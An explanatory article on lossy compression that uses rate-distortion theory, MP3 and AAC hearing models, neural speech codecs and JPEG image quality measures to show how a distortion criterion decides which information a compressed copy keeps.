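# Lossy compression and distortion criteria: deciding what information can be discarded

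## What a distortion criterion is and what it decides

Lossy compression shortens data by permanently discarding part of it. A lossless method, such as the one behind ZIP files, lets a computer rebuild the original exactly. A lossy method, such as MP3 for music or JPEG for photographs, recovers only an approximation, but the file can be many times smaller. A recording may lose its faintest sounds, a photograph's colours may be slightly off, or a set of minutes may omit half the discussion. Before anyone can rank two methods, somebody has to decide how bad each such error is. A distortion criterion, or distortion measure, is a rule for deciding this. It assigns a penalty to every pairing of an original with a decoder's reconstruction or a user's action.

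Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Given a distortion criterion, the theory gives the length of the shortest description that keeps the average distortion within a limit, but the criterion has to be chosen separately. Engineers have built serviceable criteria for music and photographs from facts about hearing and sight. For text, the choice is open to dispute, and there may be no agreed criterion for tasks that nobody has specified yet or for the notes an AI agent keeps while it works. These cases raise the question of why relevance is so hard to define for a general intelligence, which might need any fact for any purpose.

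### Sources, bits and entropy

Information theory describes a source, meaning whatever produces the data, entirely by the probabilities of its possible outputs. Shannon gave the reason at the start of his 1948 paper. A designer does not know which message will be sent, so the system has to work for every possible message. He granted that messages usually mean something, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

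Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount a two-position switch can store. Three switches have eight combinations of positions, so three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, and N bits can distinguish 2^N. When some possibilities are more likely than others, a code can use fewer bits on average by giving the common ones shorter labels, as Morse code does with its single dot for the letter E. Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. With labels of equal length, each report would take two bits. If the station instead writes 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, the average report takes ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, and a reader can still recover every report exactly.

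No lossless code can beat that average. The figure of 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits needed to record its output exactly:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of output x. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip. A coin that lands heads only 11 times in 100 has an entropy of almost exactly half a bit, because long runs of tails are cheap to describe.

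In the station's code, an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The same quantity, called logarithmic loss, is used to penalize forecasts. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the event that happened. It is one bit if that probability was 50%, three bits if it was an eighth, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster announces the true probabilities, and that lowest average is the entropy. A forecaster who wrongly believed the four kinds of weather were equally likely would have a loss of 2 bits per report, a quarter of a bit more than necessary.

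One more quantity is needed, for how much a copy tells about its original. Suppose a friend writes down a series of fair coin flips and gets 11% of them wrong at random. A person holding the friend's list could recover the true series from a record of where the mistakes are, and since mistakes behave like the 11% coin above, that record takes about half a bit per flip. Without the list, the series takes a full bit per flip. The list is therefore worth half a bit per flip, and this saving is the mutual information between the list and the flips:

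I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average number of bits still needed to describe X to someone who already has Y. A friend who got half the flips wrong at random would supply zero bits.

### The cost of an error

*Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook (1991), defines a distortion measure as a function d(x, x̂) that assigns a non-negative number to each pair of a source symbol x and a reproduction x̂ (read "x-hat"). Hamming distortion, which counts errors, is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Squared-error distortion is (x − x̂)², so an error of 3 counts nine times as much as an error of 1. The distortion of a sequence is the average distortion of its symbols.

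Squared error is the usual choice for measured quantities. Cover and Thomas attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its connection with least-squares prediction, not to any resemblance to human judgement. They point out that a speech waveform and a copy shifted slightly in time can sound very similar yet have a large squared error between them. The same is true of a pure tone. Delaying a tone of 1,000 cycles a second by half a millisecond inverts it, so the difference between the copy and the original is twice the original at every instant, and the squared error is four times the tone's power. Silence has a squared error of only one times the tone's power, so by this criterion it is a better copy than the delayed tone.

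Shannon derived the form of the criterion, an average over pairs of original and recovered messages, from weaker demands. He held that a system's accuracy depends entirely on the joint probability of each original and each recovered message. A criterion must at least let us rank any two systems by fidelity, with ties allowed, so we can represent it by a number computed from those probabilities. He then assumed that a very long sample of the source is almost certainly typical of the source as a whole, and that we can estimate a system's quality from a long enough stretch of input and output. It follows that the number is the average of some function ρ(x, y) of the original x and the recovered message y. Shannon compared ρ to a distance but noted that it lacks some properties of one. For instance, it need not be symmetric, since reading "safe" where the original had "unsafe" may be a worse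 error than the reverse.

Averaging over items is a real restriction, because an average can stay low while one item in a thousand is badly wrong. Cover and Thomas remark that one might reasonably judge a sequence by its worst error instead, and that their theory does not directly apply to that case.

### The rate-distortion function

A lossy code works on blocks. The encoder takes n items from the source and replaces them with the number of an entry in a codebook, a list of possible reproductions that encoder and decoder share. The decoder looks up the entry. If the codebook has 2^(nR) entries, the number takes nR bits to write down, which is R bits per item, and R is the rate of the code. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate at which codes can hold the average distortion to D or less. The central theorem equates this with a minimum that one can compute without designing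 any code:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), taken over all p(x̂|x) for which the expected value of d(X,X̂) is at most D

The number of bits per item that a code needs is the least information the reproductions can carry about the originals while the average distortion stays at or below D. This minimum is taken over every possible way of turning originals into reproductions, including random ones. Any further detail about the originals is not needed to meet the criterion.

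A counting argument shows where the mutual information comes from. There are 2^1000 possible series of 1,000 coin flips. If the user tolerates 110 wrong flips, each codebook entry can represent the roughly 2^500 series that differ from it in at most 110 places. Covering all 2^1000 series therefore takes at least about 2^500 entries, and identifying one of them takes 500 bits, or half a bit per flip. Shannon proved that a codebook of nearly this size is also sufficient. He considered codebooks filled at random from the likely reproductions and showed that, for long blocks, almost every one leaves hardly any original uncovered, so his proof did not require constructing a particular codebook.

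The theorem guarantees that good codes exist at any rate above R(D), and that no code can hold the distortion to D at a rate below R(D). To apply it, the designer must know the probabilities of the source and be given the criterion. Cover and Thomas state the theorem for items that come independently from one known distribution, with a distortion measure that has a finite maximum, though they note that it extends to well-behaved continuous sources. Codes approach the limit only as blocks grow long, which can make it unreachable in practice, since nobody could store or search a random codebook of 2^500 entries. R(D) is also often hard to calculate. Shannon wrote in 1948 that his general formulas were difficult to evaluate, and that rates were known for only a few very simple cases.

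### Two standard results

The fair coin is one of the simple cases. With error counting as the criterion,

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

for D up to one half. The function h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At D = 0.11 it is 0.50, so a user who tolerates 11% wrong flips needs half the bits. The first errors buy the most. Allowing 1% of flips to be wrong already brings the rate down to 0.92 bits per flip; at 25% the rate is 0.19; at 50% it is zero, since guessing does as well.

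These figures are better than the obvious method achieves. Keeping every second flip and guessing the others halves the record but gets 25% of all the flips wrong, while the limit at that rate is 11%. Even very short blocks can provide part of the gain. Suppose the encoder groups the flips in threes and keeps one bit per group, recording whether heads or tails was in the majority. The decoder writes the majority result three times. This reproduces two of the eight possible groups (all heads, all tails) perfectly and gets one flip wrong in each of the other six, so the error rate is 25%. Keeping the first flip of each group and guessing the other two uses the same number of bits but gets a third of the flips wrong. The limit for long blocks at this rate, one bit for three flips, is about 17%.

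For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the formula becomes h(p) − h(D), and the rate falls to zero once D reaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. Suppose a machine's log shows a fault in one reading out of a hundred. If the criterion counts errors and the tolerance is 1%, the shortest acceptable log is an empty one, which a reader takes to mean "no fault" throughout. Only 1% of its entries are wrong, but those are the faults that the log was meant to record. This result is correct for a criterion that counts all errors equally. With a penalty of 100 for a missed fault and 1 for a false alarm, the empty log would have an average penalty of 1 per reading, a hundred times a tolerance of 0.01, so the faults would have to be kept.

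For a quantity that follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with variance σ², under squared error,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

for D up to σ², and zero beyond that. Suppose that the heights in some population have a standard deviation σ of 8 cm. With no information about a person, the best guess is the average height, and the typical error (the square root of D) is 8 cm. One bit per person brings it down to 4 cm, two bits to 2 cm, three bits to 1 cm. Each halving of the typical error costs one bit, and each bit divides the squared error by four.

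Shannon observed that a continuous quantity would take infinitely many binary digits to specify exactly, and that in practice people want it only to within a certain tolerance. Anyone who stores heights therefore has to round them, and rounding to the nearest centimetre is already a judgement about which differences matter. Storing coin flips doesn't require a distortion criterion, because every result can be kept exactly.

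The limit of 4 cm for one bit again applies to long blocks. If each person is encoded separately, the best single bit indicates whether the person is above or below average height. The decoder then outputs the mean of that half, which is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 6.4 cm, from the average, and the typical error is 4.8 cm. Cover and Thomas call the advantage of long blocks somewhat surprising because it holds even when the items are independent. They explain that describing items separately produces a rectangular grid of reproduction points, which fills space inefficiently.

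They also work out how to divide a budget of bits among several independent Gaussian quantities to minimise the total squared error. Quantities whose variance exceeds a certain threshold receive enough bits to bring their error down to it, and the rest receive none. With three readings of variance 16, 4 and 0.25 and a threshold of 1, the first reading gets two bits, the second gets one, and the decoder reports the average value of the third. Discarding the third reading adds little squared error because it varies little, but the calculation does not take into account how important that reading may be.

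### One number, one bit, three criteria

For a fixed source and rate, the distortion criterion determines which facts are kept. Suppose the source produces a whole number from 0 to 7, each equally likely. An exact record takes three bits, but only one is available.

With no information, the best guess under squared error is the mean, 3.5, which gives an average squared error of 5.25. The best single bit indicates whether the number lies in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7). The decoder then outputs 1.5 or 5.5, and the average squared error falls to 1.25. This bit gives no information about whether the number is odd or even, since each half contains two of each.

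Now suppose the numbers are house numbers on a street with even houses on one side and odd houses on the other, and the user only needs to know which pavement to take. The distortion is 0 if the reproduction has the right parity (odd or even) and 1 otherwise. The best bit records parity, which reduces the distortion to zero. The bit that was best under squared error is useless to this user, who would choose the wrong pavement half the time. The parity bit is nearly as useless to someone who cares about squared error. With it, the best reproduction is 3 for even numbers and 4 for odd ones, and the average squared error is 5, compared with 5.25 with no information at all.

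Written in binary, the numbers run from 000 to 111. The first digit shows whether a number is in the lower or upper half, and the last digit shows its parity. The three digits account for 4, 1 and 0.25 of the original squared error of 5.25, so a squared-error code keeps them in that order and drops parity first. This ranking comes from the criterion rather than the source, in which the digits are independent, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and take exactly one bit each to record.

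Under logarithmic loss, the decoder answers with probabilities for the eight numbers instead of a single number. With no information, it assigns each number a probability of 1/8, and the loss is 3 bits. Given either of the two bits above, it can rule out four numbers and assign 1/4 to each of the rest, which reduces the loss to 2 bits. All 35 ways of splitting the eight numbers into two groups of four give this same loss.

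| Bit kept | Average squared error | Chance of wrong parity | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 50% | 3 bits |
| Lower or upper half | 1.25 | 50% | 2 bits |
| Odd or even | 5 | 0% | 2 bits |

The tie in the last column holds for any source. When the task is to predict the original itself under logarithmic loss, the rate-distortion function is H(X) − D, so every bit of information about the original removes one bit of loss, whatever the information concerns. Such a criterion can measure how much information a record keeps, but it can't determine which information to keep. It can do so once the designer names a second quantity that the record must help to predict, called a relevance variable. If that variable is parity, keeping the parity bit leaves no loss, while keeping the other bit leaves the full amount.

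The criterion also determines what counts as a perfect record. Under squared error, zero distortion requires all three bits of the house number. The person choosing a pavement needs only one bit for zero distortion, and the rate-distortion function of the house number under that person's criterion is 1 − h(D), the same as for a coin.

### Where the criterion comes from

Shannon's 1948 examples of distortion criteria included squared error, a version of squared error that weights sound frequencies differently, and absolute difference. He also included a criterion with no formula. For speech and music, he wrote, "The structure of the ear and brain determine implicitly an evaluation," which he then corrected to "a number of evaluations". One of these was intelligibility, measured by the fraction of words the listener misinterprets. By that measure, a flat, buzzing voice could count as a perfect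 copy of a singer if the listener understood every word, which is presumably why one evaluation was not enough.

Shannon could not write this ρ down, but he held that sufficient experimentation could determine it in principle. He cited experiments showing that the ear is relatively insensitive to phase (the timing of a wave's peaks, which ruins the delayed tone's score under squared error) and that its sensitivity to loudness and pitch is roughly logarithmic. Later engineers would add masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. The intelligibility criterion also fits awkwardly with the paper's opening remark on meaning. An exact copy preserves a message's meaning without anyone having to know what it is, but when only part of the message can be kept and an error means a misunderstood word, the designer needs to know what listeners understand.

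In 1948 Shannon dealt mainly with continuous signals and treated symbols such as letters as a special case with a tacit criterion, the frequency of errors. In *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959), he made that criterion explicit and open to choice. The source produces letters from a finite alphabet, and the user supplies a table of non-negative numbers in which the entry d_ij is the penalty for reproducing letter i as letter j. The average distortion is the sum of these penalties, each weighted by the probability that the system makes that substitution. Each tolerated level d has a rate R(d), and for coding purposes the source behaves like one that generates information at that lower rate. For the log with its missed faults, the table has two rows and two columns.

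Berger and Gibson report in their 1998 survey, *Lossy source coding*, that the theory had relatively little impact on practical compression systems for its first 25 years, although its concepts later became an important part of many of them.

In both of Shannon's papers, the source probabilities and a table of distortion values are the inputs, and the lowest sufficient rate is the output. The formula doesn't test whether the table suits the person who will use the copy. With a badly chosen table, it can give the lowest rate for keeping the leading digits of a house number when the user needs to know whether the number is odd or even. Filling in the table therefore requires knowledge of the user, which Shannon expected to come from experiments on listeners in the case of speech and music.

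## Recorded music: discarding what listeners cannot hear

For recorded music, experiments on listeners have largely supplied the distortion criterion, as Shannon expected. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples a second in each of two channels, at 16 bits a sample, or 1,411 kilobits a second. An MP3 file at the common setting of 128 kilobits a second uses about one bit for every eleven on the disc. Lossless methods typically save only about half, so the rest of the reduction requires discarding part of the sound. An MP3 encoder relies on masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. The encoder is designed to place the errors it introduces where the music masks them.

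### How an encoder places its errors

*MP3 and AAC Explained* (Brandenburg, 1999) describes the procedure that MP3 shares with its successor, AAC (Advanced Audio Coding). The encoder cuts the recording into short blocks, and a filter bank splits each block into narrow frequency components, 576 in MP3 and up to 1,024 in AAC. The encoder then rounds each component's value. Coarser rounding takes fewer bits but adds a larger error, which, if audible, sounds like noise at about the same frequency. To decide how coarsely to round, the encoder uses a model of hearing to estimate how much noise the music will mask in each frequency band. If the rounding noise stays below this masking threshold in every band, the copy should sound the same as the original.

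The encoder divides up the bits with two nested loops. The inner loop makes the rounding coarser across the whole block until the result fits the available bits. The outer loop compares the noise in each band with the threshold. If a band has too much noise, the outer loop makes the rounding finer there and runs the inner loop again. This moves bits from bands where the music hides the noise to bands where it would be heard. At low rates, there may be no way to divide the bits that satisfies every band. The loops would then run forever, so the encoder needs a stopping rule. Designers also usually loosen the hearing model to suit the rate.

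The MPEG standards specify the file format and the decoder but not the encoder. Two MP3 encoders can therefore apply different distortion criteria and both produce valid files. Brandenburg notes that an encoder with no hearing model could comply with the standard, though its output would sound very bad on a large selection of music.

James Johnston, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described an early and fully documented hearing model in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (1988). He divides the spectrum into about 25 critical bands, ranges of frequency within which sounds mask one another strongly. He adds up the energy in each band and spreads some of it to the neighbouring bands, since masking extends across their edges. He then subtracts a margin that depends on the kind of sound, which gives the masking threshold. Noise hides a tone that is 5.5 decibels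 weaker, but a tone hides noise only if the noise is weaker by 14.5 decibels plus the number of the band. For sounds in between, the margin is a weighted average of the two. Wherever the threshold is below the quietest sound a person can hear, he raises it to that level.

In the tenth band, around 1,200 cycles a second, the margin is 5.5 decibels for a hiss and 24.5 for a pure tone. The rounding error may therefore have 28% of the power of the hiss but only about 0.4% of the power of the tone. By the Gaussian formula of the previous section, the hiss needs roughly one bit per component and the tone four, although a tone occupies few components. The criterion is still a form of squared error, with a separate weight for each band, and the encoder recalculates the weights every few hundredths of a second as the music changes.

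Masking is also limited in time. A rounding error spreads over the whole block, so when castanets strike late in a block, some of the noise comes before the strike. The strike masks this noise only for a very short time before it. If the noise starts earlier, listeners hear a "pre-echo", which Brandenburg counts among the hardest faults to avoid. AAC reduces pre-echo by switching to shorter blocks for sudden sounds.

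An encoder can discard the highest frequencies without calculating masking. Many young people can hear single sounds at 20,000 cycles per second, but Brandenburg knew of no experiment showing beyond doubt that anyone could tell full music from the same music with everything above about 16,000 removed. He recommends removing these frequencies because the bits used to encode them could instead be used to encode lower frequencies cleanly.

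### Perceptual entropy

Johnston also used the masking threshold to estimate how few bits an indistinguishable copy needs. He calculated the threshold for a short section of sound, then counted the bits required to record the spectrum with the error at that threshold. He called this count perceptual entropy. *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria* (Johnston, 1988) reports an average of 1.4 bits per sample and a peak of 2.1 for telephone speech. For music with frequencies up to 15,000 cycles a second, 1.8% of the 64-millisecond sections needed more than 2 bits per sample and none needed more than 2.23, compared with the 16 bits per sample used on a compact disc.

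Perceptual entropy estimates one point on the rate-distortion curve, the rate at which the distortion becomes inaudible. It is less certain than R(D) for a coin, because Johnston counted the bits for one way of rounding a spectrum, without searching over all possible codes, and because the count depends on the accuracy of the hearing model. Piano and flute had low perceptual entropy despite their reputation among engineers for being hard to encode, while rock and unaccompanied singing had high perceptual entropy.

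At 128 kilobits a second, a stereo file has 1.45 bits for each sample on the disc. An encoder can save bits by coding what the two channels share, and can pass unused bits from easy blocks to hard ones. Even so, the rate is below the peaks that Johnston measured, so some passages will probably suffer audibly.

### Blind listening tests

Johnston tested whether people could hear the difference between original music and the output of his own encoder at a generous 4 bits per sample. The 43 listeners heard pairs of two-second clips, one original and one coded, from 14 pieces of music and had to pick the original. They picked it 47% of the time, about what guessing would give. To check that they could hear small faults, he also included a few organ clips with noise added 60 decibels below the music. Listeners picked the clean version of those clips 87% of the time.

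The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications standards, sets out a stricter procedure in *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). A listener can switch at will between three versions of a clip. The first is the original. The other two are the original again and the coded copy, in an order that neither the listener nor the person running the test knows. The listener grades both against the first, from 5 for an imperceptible difference to 1 for a very annoying one. Switching has to be almost instantaneous because people's memory for sound is unreliable over longer periods. About 20 expert listeners are often enough.

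*Report on the MPEG-2 AAC Stereo Verification Tests* (Meares, Watanabe and Scheirer, 1998) describes a test of this kind at the Japanese broadcaster NHK. A selection panel listened to 42 recordings and kept the ten that best exposed coding faults, including castanets, a harpsichord and Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied "Tom's Diner". Thirty-one audio professionals, none of them developers of the AAC systems under test, each graded 80 clips. Time was short, so up to three people listened to a tape together instead of switching between versions themselves. Listeners in one of the three seats detected significantly fewer faults than those in one of the others, and the main analysis excluded them, leaving 22 people.

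At 128 kilobits a second, these listeners could not reliably tell the best version of AAC from the original on eight of the ten recordings, compared with three for MP3. AAC's average grade on its worst recording was 4.42, while MP3's was 1.63, between "annoying" and "very annoying". The systems did not differ significantly on songs by Tracy Chapman and Dire Straits or on a piece by Ornette Coleman. The test used encoders from 1997 and deliberately difficult material, so its grades are weak evidence of how a typical MP3 sounds now. Looking at the worst recording reveals problems that an average distortion can hide.

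Listening tests take time, so engineers have long wanted a formula to replace them. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the music with the power of the error, is a poor substitute because a perceptual encoder deliberately accepts a worse ratio to move the error to where the music masks it. Brandenburg wrote that researchers who still judge such encoders by this ratio "have not understood what they are doing." A better substitute is PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality), an ITU method that uses a model of hearing to compare the copy with the original and estimate the grade a listening panel would give. Brandenburg thought PEAQ could replace panels in some cases but not in large, careful comparisons. An automatic score based on the same knowledge of hearing as the encoder may also have the same flaws.

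### Why the criterion is obtainable

Music compression has several advantages over many other kinds of compression. Nearly everyone who plays a song file wants to listen to it, so the designer can plan for one kind of user. People's ears are also much alike and change little from one generation to the next. Johnston took his masking margins from laboratory measurements, some of them decades old, and they worked on 43 people who had not taken part in those measurements. A listener can also compare a copy with the original in seconds, so designers soon discover when a criterion is bad.

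Listeners agree most on whether they can hear a difference at all. When the bit rate is too low for a clean copy, they disagree about which audible faults are preferable. For stereo at 64 kilobits per second or less, an encoder can keep more of the treble or reproduce the rest of the sound more cleanly. Brandenburg called this choice "a hotly contested question of taste" and had seen trained listeners completely disagree about it.

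### Re-encoding, other ears and other uses

A criterion fitted to human listeners can fail when another encoder compresses the file again. Radio programmes often go through several encoders, for instance when a reporter records an interview and sends it to the studio, and the station broadcasts it. Marston and Mason, engineers at the BBC, explained in 2005 that the second encoder treats the noise that the first one hid in the music as part of the signal, and may calculate that it will mask further noise. If five encoders each added independent noise exactly at the masking threshold, the total would be five times the permitted power, or 7 decibels too much.

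With other European broadcasters, Marston and Mason tested 36 chains of five encoders on nine recordings. They found that the combined effect could be highly damaging even when each stage did little harm, and they could not attribute it to any particular combination. PEAQ's grades broadly matched the human panels' ranking of the chains, but a chain that listeners rated "fair" could receive a PEAQ grade between "annoying" and "very annoying". Marston and Mason attributed the mismatch to the fact that PEAQ estimates how annoying the difference from the original is, while their listeners had rated the quality of each version from 0 to 100.

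The listeners in such tests are also not a representative sample of the public. Marston and Mason rejected anyone who usually could not tell the original from a version with frequencies above 10 kHz removed, and most of those rejected were over 50. The ITU states that, in principle, a test result holds only for the experts who took part. Relying on experts is cautious for most music, since other people will probably miss any fault that experts miss. It also means that the files keep detail that many older listeners cannot hear.

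Lossy compression causes more serious problems when a recording is used for something other than listening. An acoustician studying an instrument's highest overtones will find nothing above the cutoff frequency in an MP3 file. A sound engineer who turns up one frequency band of a decoded recording changes the balance that the masking estimate depended on, which may make hidden noise audible.

### Speech codecs that change words

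A copy that only has to sound good can contain wrong speech sounds, as recent speech codecs (paired encoders and decoders) show. A neural speech codec uses trained networks to turn a recording into a series of codebook entries and then generate speech from them. Some work at a few hundred bits a second, hundreds of times less than a 128-kilobit MP3. If the entries do not contain enough information to identify a speech sound, the decoder can still produce a plausible one. Yi and Kim (2026), in *From Hallucination to Articulation*, call a wrong sound produced this way a phoneme hallucination, and it may be perfectly clean. When an MP3 encoder runs short of bits, listeners can tell that something is missing because the sound is rough or muffled, but a clean wrong word gives no such sign to someone who has only the copy.

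Yi and Kim measured the damage by running speech recognisers on the codec's output and counting wrong words. One recogniser got 1.7% of words wrong on the original recordings and 11.2% on copies compressed to 187.5 bits a second by a codec trained with a common method for preserving speech content. When they instead trained the codec with a penalty that grew when a recogniser transcribed the copy differently from the original, the error rate fell to 4.6%. The first version nonetheless scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of sound quality.

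Human judgements also depended on what people were asked to compare. Eleven audio experts rated the two versions about equally similar to the originals, but 18 English speakers who compared the copies with the written text found the version trained on transcriptions significantly better. Yi and Kim used recordings of a single speaker, so their error rates may not apply to other voices.

Other codecs can also damage the words more than the sound. In *NanoCodec* (2025), character errors in transcripts rose from 2.4% to 6.5% as the bit rate fell from 1.78 to 0.8 kilobits a second, while audio quality and likeness to the speaker's voice suffered less. That codec is meant to supply training data for speech language models, which would then learn from the wrong words. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens Across Architectures, Corpora, and Noise* (2026) compares 12 codecs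 and finds one whose transcripts were clearly damaged although its acoustic errors were in the same range as the others'. Some decoders that generate speech afresh scored higher for naturalness than the recordings they were copying, a conflict between realism and accuracy that also arises with photographs.

*Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) traces part of the failure at low rates to a mistake in how engineers usually train codecs that send few codebook entries per second. With the mistake corrected, speech remained intelligible at rates as low as 192 bits a second, and intelligibility fell gradually as each entry had to represent more speech sounds.

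## Photographs: from squared error to images that merely look real

People can judge a copy of a photograph in seconds, as they can with music. The Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee behind the JPEG format, relied on such judgements to choose its method. Wallace (1992), in *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard*, reports that blind assessments of picture quality reduced 12 proposals to three in June 1987, and that the eventual winner produced the best pictures in a stricter round the following January. An uncompressed colour photograph usually takes 24 bits per pixel, and lossless coding typically saves only about half of that. By Wallace's guideline figures, a JPEG copy at 1.5 to 2 bits per pixel is usually indistinguishable from the original, and one at 0.25 to 0.5 bits per pixel has moderate to good quality.

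### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder usually begins by converting the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one number for brightness and two for colour. People see fine detail mainly in brightness, so the encoder can store the colour at a lower resolution. If it keeps only every second value of each colour component along each row, it stores an average of two numbers per pixel instead of three. It then compresses the brightness and the two colour components separately, as if they were three grey pictures.

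The encoder cuts each of these pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each giving the amount of one fixed pattern in the block. The first pattern is uniform. The others vary in brightness across the block, down it, or both, and range from a single gradual change to changes at every pixel. Adding the patterns in these amounts restores the block, so this step loses nothing apart from small arithmetic errors. The transform helps because brightness in most photographs changes slowly from one pixel to the next, which leaves the coefficients of the finer patterns close to zero.

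The loss comes from rounding, called quantisation. A table gives a step size for each of the 64 coefficients. The encoder divides each coefficient by its step and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies by the step again. A coefficient of 46 with a step of 24 gives 1.92, so the encoder stores 2 and the decoder recovers 48. A coefficient of 9 with a step of 99 gives 0.09, which rounds to 0, so that pattern disappears from the copy.

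Both steps come from the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, where 24 applies to a pattern of medium fineness and 99 to the finest. The flat pattern has a step of 16. Its coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness, so rounding shifts the average by at most one level on a scale of 256. For the finest pattern, the encoder rounds any coefficient of magnitude 49 or less to zero, which can remove a ripple of up to about 12 levels. The table allows much larger errors in fine texture than in overall brightness because viewers are less likely to notice errors in fine texture.

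Wallace explains that each step should ideally equal the smallest change in its pattern that a viewer can notice. Researchers can measure these thresholds, but the thresholds vary with the picture, the display and the viewing distance. The standard's example tables come from an experiment with one television format and are for information only. In *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, Andrew Watson, a vision scientist at NASA, starts from the user's freedom to supply the table, which travels with the compressed file. The user should choose the one that gives the best visual quality for the available bits. The standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), also leaves some decoding choices open. It describes two ways of turning coarsely rounded coefficients back into values, one of which tends to look better on high-bandwidth displays and the other on lower-bandwidth ones.

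Wallace works through one block from a real image. After rounding, 58 of its 64 coefficients are zero. The encoder stores the other six and an end-of-block marker in 31 bits, compared with 512 bits for the original pixels. Every pixel in the decoded block is within 5 levels of its original value.

### Why engineers use squared error

JPEG's table gives each pattern its own weight, but engineers comparing whole images have mostly used squared error, often converted to decibels and reported as the peak signal-to-noise ratio. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list its advantages. It has no settings to choose and needs only one multiplication and two additions per pixel. Squared errors from independent sources add up. The measure is smooth, so engineers can often find the best design with a formula or a routine search. It is also a convention, so researchers need it to compare new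 methods with published ones.

Squared error is also convenient because transforms such as JPEG's leave its total unchanged, so an encoder can compute the damage from the coefficients without rebuilding the picture. Rounding a coefficient of 46 to 48 adds 4 to the block's total, and rounding one of 9 to 0 adds 81. By this measure the second rounding is about twenty times as damaging as the first, although the quantization table's designers chose the large step for the second coefficient because viewers would hardly see the loss.

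Wang and Bovik show the weakness of squared error with a photograph of Einstein. They altered it in six ways and adjusted the strength of each so that the squared errors all fell between 306 and 313. Shifting the brightness or stretching the contrast leaves a good portrait, but the versions with random noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression are plainly damaged. Moving the picture slightly to one side is hardly visible, yet it raises the squared error to about 870, nearly three times that of the blurred version.

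They trace these failures to assumptions implicit in the formula. Squared error doesn't depend on where pixels are, so shuffling the original and the copy in the same way leaves the score unchanged. It also doesn't depend on whether an error is positive or negative. Adding 20 levels to every pixel gives the same score as adding 20 to some and subtracting 20 from others at random, though the first copy is only brighter and the second is covered in speckle. The formula doesn't measure how the error relates to the picture, and it counts all pixels equally. Yet evenly spread noise looks severe on a face or a clear sky and nearly vanishes in patterned areas, where the pattern hides it.

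### Structural similarity

Wang and Bovik's preferred alternative is structural similarity (SSIM), which they had developed with colleagues. It compares small patches from the same place in the two images and averages the results. Suppose the pixels of the original patch have average brightness m and standard deviation s, the copy has m′ and s′, and r is the correlation between the two sets of pixels. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero,

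SSIM = [2mm′ / (m² + m′²)] × [2ss′ / (s² + s′²)] × r

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. Each equals 1 when the patches agree, and so does the product.

In a patch with an average brightness of 100, adding 20 levels everywhere produces a squared error of 400 and affects only the first factor, so SSIM is 0.98. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 also produces a squared error of 400, but SSIM is then 0.11 in a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 5 and 0.95 in a strongly patterned patch with a standard deviation of 60.

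When the average brightness of a patch does not change, SSIM equals 1 minus the squared error divided by (s² + s′²). It therefore weights squared error separately for each patch, just as Johnston's criterion for music weighted it separately for each frequency band.

The scores for the Einstein portraits show how well this correction works. The last column gives scores for a later version, complex wavelet SSIM, which compares ripples within the patches and tolerates small movements.

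| Change to the portrait | Squared error | SSIM | Complex wavelet SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shifted | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretched | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Blurred | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Moved to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Rotated anticlockwise | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |

SSIM separates the good portraits from the damaged ones among the first five, but gives its lowest score to the one that has only been shifted. The later version corrects this and, unlike basic SSIM, rates the noisy portrait well above the blurred one. Wang and Bovik, judging their own invention, report that SSIM did remarkably well in large studies with human viewers, across many kinds of image and damage, but they consider it unlikely that any one measure works in all situations.

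They also describe visual information fidelity, which estimates the mutual information between the original scene and what a viewer perceives in the copy, then divides it by the information the same viewer would get from the original. The estimate includes a model of noise in the visual system, so detail too faint for the eye counts for little. In the house-number example, the designer could not use mutual information alone to decide which bits to keep, and here too the preference for visible detail comes from the model of the viewer.

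### Measures taken from neural networks

SSIM is a short formula based on ideas about vision, whereas a later measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares images using a neural network trained to name the objects in photographs. Each layer of the network turns an image into a set of numerical maps that respond to different features. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation. LPIPS passes both images through the network, takes the maps from several layers, multiplies each map by a learned weight, and computes the squared difference between the two images' maps. It then averages the differences over the picture and adds up the layers. The result is again a weighted squared error, but between features and with weights fitted to human judgments.

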